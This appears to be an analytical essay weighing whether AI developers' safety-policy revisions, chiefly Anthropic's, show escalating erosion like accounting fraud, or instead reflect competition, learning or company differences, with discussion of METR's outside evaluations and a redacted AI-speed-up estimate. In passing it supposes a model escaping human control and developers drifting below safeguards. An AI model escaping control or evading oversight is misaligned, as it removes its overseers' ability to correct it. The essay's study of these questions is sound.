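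The timing counts against a simple slide from small revisions to version 3.0. According to Thomas, many Anthropic employees had access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, so the revisions of March and May 2025 can't have given the company the idea. The October 2024 revision could have, because it came three months before that January. No published internal document shows that it did, whereas in the WorldCom case there are messages in which managers demanded the ratio that false entries had produced.

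One change could still make the next easier through its effect on a developer's reputation. Thezvi argues that commitments were enforceable because breaking them made people angry. Once people expect a developer to change its mind, they will be less angry the next time, so the next change does the developer less harm. But a developer that has just lost people's trust may also take more care with its next promise, and the record is too short to show which effect is stronger.

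### Why a missed date is not a misstated profit

When a company overstates its profit, the overstatement later reverses and adds to the next year's shortfall. A missed deadline doesn't compound this way. For example, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late, but the delay did not make the next round harder.

A promise to have safeguards ready before a model reaches some capability is different, because the gap between safeguards and capabilities can widen. Suppose a developer scores both on the same scale and promises that its safeguards will always match its models' capabilities.

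| Year | Capability | Safeguards | Gap under the original promise | Gap if the developer now promises only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 | – |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The gap grows quickly, much like the entries of a manager whose profit target keeps rising. But the gap of 20 in year three depends only on that year's capability and safeguards. It doesn't include the previous year's gap of 5, whereas a manager's entry would also have to cover the reversal of the previous year's entry.

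The developer can also close the gap by lowering its promise, as the last column shows, but this leaves the models as dangerous as before. The café supplier can't do this because it doesn't write the accounting rules. Lowering the promise makes fraud less likely because it removes the pressure to hide anything, but it may also remove the pressure to build better safeguards.

AI research has one feedback loop that resembles a reversal. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A developer that uses a powerful new model in its own research may therefore reach the next threshold sooner. If safeguards take a year to build and the next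 threshold was a year away, doubling the pace leaves six months to build them. But this would happen even if the developer had kept every promise about the first model, so lapses don't cause it.

### Open revisions and a figure just below two

Accounting fraud depends on concealment, while Anthropic publishes its policy revisions and usually gives reasons. People who read a new policy can object, leave the company or stop relying on it, but investors can't respond to false accounts in these ways because nothing in the accounts reveals that they are false.

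The closer parallels are changes that Anthropic made without drawing attention to them, such as the 2024 exception in a footnote and the testing promise that it left out of its 2025 summary. Anyone who compared the two texts could see even these changes. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish any new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences from the old one, so a secret revision would itself be a breach.

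The closest parallel to an optimistic accounting estimate is a number in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, which kept the company below its threshold for automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

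METR did its own calculation, which gave 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was probably true, but it left out how close the figure was to 2. This resembles choosing a bad-debt allowance at the favourable end of a defensible range. The measurement was also far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its later assessment, METR estimated the speed-up on a benchmark index at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

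Anthropic's next steps don't look like the start of a fraud. A manager who has skewed an estimate and missed the target tends to skew the next one further. Anthropic, by contrast, had let METR see the private figures, and within days of METR's published criticism in early November, the company declared that it had met the threshold. But admitting this had much lighter consequences after Anthropic dropped its old rules in February. The episode supports both Anthropic's argument that lighter consequences make honest assessments easier and the critics' complaint that crossing a threshold no longer stops anything.

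### One abrupt change or the last of several

The text of Anthropic's policy changed abruptly in February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the change as a switch of starting point. The old policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. A company could have widened its exceptions for years without making that switch.

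Staff had discussed the idea for about a year before the decision, and Thomas said that near-final drafts had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Thezvi, who had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", thought Anthropic should have told the public sooner. But a long internal debate is normal for a major policy, and it differs from a series of small steps that each seem harmless.

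On balance, it was a single large decision, made easier by an earlier exception. That fits the steep cliff in the bribery experiments at least as well as it fits the slippery slope. A critic watching only for small steps might have missed the decision.

The new policy may make gradual change harder to notice from now on. In comments to TIME that thezvi quotes, Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise slowly without fixed thresholds and no single moment would set off an alarm. If a company promises to stop at a line, outsiders can check whether it has crossed it. Gradual change is harder to detect if the company instead promises to publish an argument that the benefits outweigh the risks, because outsiders then have to judge whether this year's argument is slightly weaker than last year's.

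### Competition, learning and lasting differences

Anthropic's main explanation is competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single developer can slow down without regulation. The dates support this explanation, since between October 2024 and April 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added language about their rivals' conduct. Escalation within one company would not explain why all three did so in the same period.

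But Anthropic acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that a choice between pausing and falling behind careless rivals "has not yet arisen", and said it wanted to prepare for one. In November it held back a model for six weeks although no rule required it to, so it evidently had some room to slow down.

Anthropic also says it learned from experience. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the company did not know enough to choose binding commitments wisely and had sometimes chosen badly. Habryka, one of the sharpest critics, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise.

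Anthropic's 2026 changes to its requirements suggest that cost influenced the lessons it drew. Most of the additions obliged it to publish something or accept a review, while the largest removal concerned stopping development. If learning alone explained the changes, costly requirements should have become stricter about as often as they became looser. The critics' explanation has a similar weakness, because a company interested only in lower costs would have had little reason to add outside reviews.

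Lasting differences between developers also explain some of the record. xAI missed its own deadline by more than three months, while Anthropic met or nearly met most of its roadmap dates. This looks more like a difference in how much the companies care, or in how well they are organised, than like two stages of the same escalation. Such differences would produce a steady rate of lapses at each company rather than lapses that grow, but three years of data is too little to estimate a company's usual rate.

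All these explanations could be partly true. Competition probably best explains why Anthropic gave up the pause commitment, and learning explains many of the smaller changes. Escalation adds to the explanation only if the earlier changes made the February decision easier than competition alone would have, and there is little evidence that they did.

### Small increases that add up

Safety could also erode gradually across the industry without any one company following an escalation pattern. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers use marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to a baseline such as a world without AI or the developer's own previous model. At least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to their competitors' models as a baseline.

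If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a developer achieves less by guarding its own. But to rely on this argument, the developer has to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would hardly increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can do this reliably. In 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models than about its own.

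The last judgement is often wrong even when the facts are right. A terrorist may not know which model lacks safeguards, or may get more help from two models than from one. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the risk.

The researchers describe two ways in which standards could fall. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer lowers its safeguards and others quickly follow. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, each developer accepts a small increase in risk, and nobody notices the total. Suppose five developers take turns making changes that each raise the total risk by 2%. The risk is about 10% higher after one round and about 2.7 times the original level after ten.

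This comes closer to the slippery-slope account than anything in Anthropic's own record, because each reduction lowers the baseline for the next developer and makes further reductions easier to justify. The escalation would happen across the industry, so a board that reviewed only its own company's decisions could miss it. To catch it, someone would have to compare the total reduction with a fixed baseline, as the café supplier's auditor can.

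So far it is a warning, and the researchers give no example of a developer lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. They also report that Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it removed a sentence under which its adoption of safety measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, although it kept some weaker references to competitors.

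### Letting evaluators in

People hiding a growing problem usually try to keep outsiders away from it. Anthropic has reported several of its own failures, including the classifier gap, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. Reporting them makes its record look worse than that of a company that says nothing, so counting known lapses is a poor way to compare developers.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It can require redactions to those reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, under which it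 can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. WorldCom's managers were hiding fraud, so they would have been very unlikely to invite in outside accountants who could publish their findings.

The comparison with an auditor has limits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the announcement that METR had too few staff, was not independent, and had only the authority Anthropic chose to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. But METR took no payment for its November assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, whereas a company pays its auditor.

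Formal rights are also a poor guide to how much the public learns. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's earlier review of its August report, but it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasons for METR's conclusions from the public version. The earlier review relied on a single document, so there was less to redact.

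Inside access is good evidence that Anthropic isn't hiding a growing problem from everyone. It is weaker evidence against gradual drift, which can happen openly and in good faith, as it did among NASA's engineers. The access is also new, and it may partly reflect political pressure, since Anthropic granted it after signing a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

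### What would favour each reading

Much of the argument concerns the prediction that AI developers will break their safety promises when keeping them would require a large sacrifice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he could recall only one partial exception to this pattern among AI companies. The prediction is now hard to test on Anthropic, because the company has withdrawn its most demanding promise and so can no longer break it. Several future events would still provide evidence.

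| Observation | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic misses a goal, rewrites it, and cites earlier rewrites as the reason | Escalation |
| Anthropic restricts METR's access after a critical report | Escalation |
| One developer lowers its safeguards, and others follow within months | Competition |
| Anthropic restores a requirement when the reason for dropping it no longer applies | Learning |
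| The same developers keep missing dates at a steady rate while others keep theirs | Lasting differences |
| A developer gives up its lead, or a lot of revenue, to keep a written commitment | None of the critics' claims |

Thezvi had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. The six-week delay is probably too short to meet that condition. If Anthropic extends it in January while its competitors release new models, the case that Anthropic has met the condition will be stronger.

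The most demanding promise still in force is to delay development when Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't yet show that the risk is contained. Whether that promise requires a delay has been an open question since November, when Anthropic declared that the threshold for automated research had been met. Anthropic could avoid the delay without breaking its policy by concluding that a rival is close behind. It might sincerely believe that, and it might be right, but it would be making a convenient estimate of something outsiders can't observe, which is how the slippery slope in accounting is supposed to begin. METR now has some access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to check part of that estimate, if its agreements allow it to compare the two companies.
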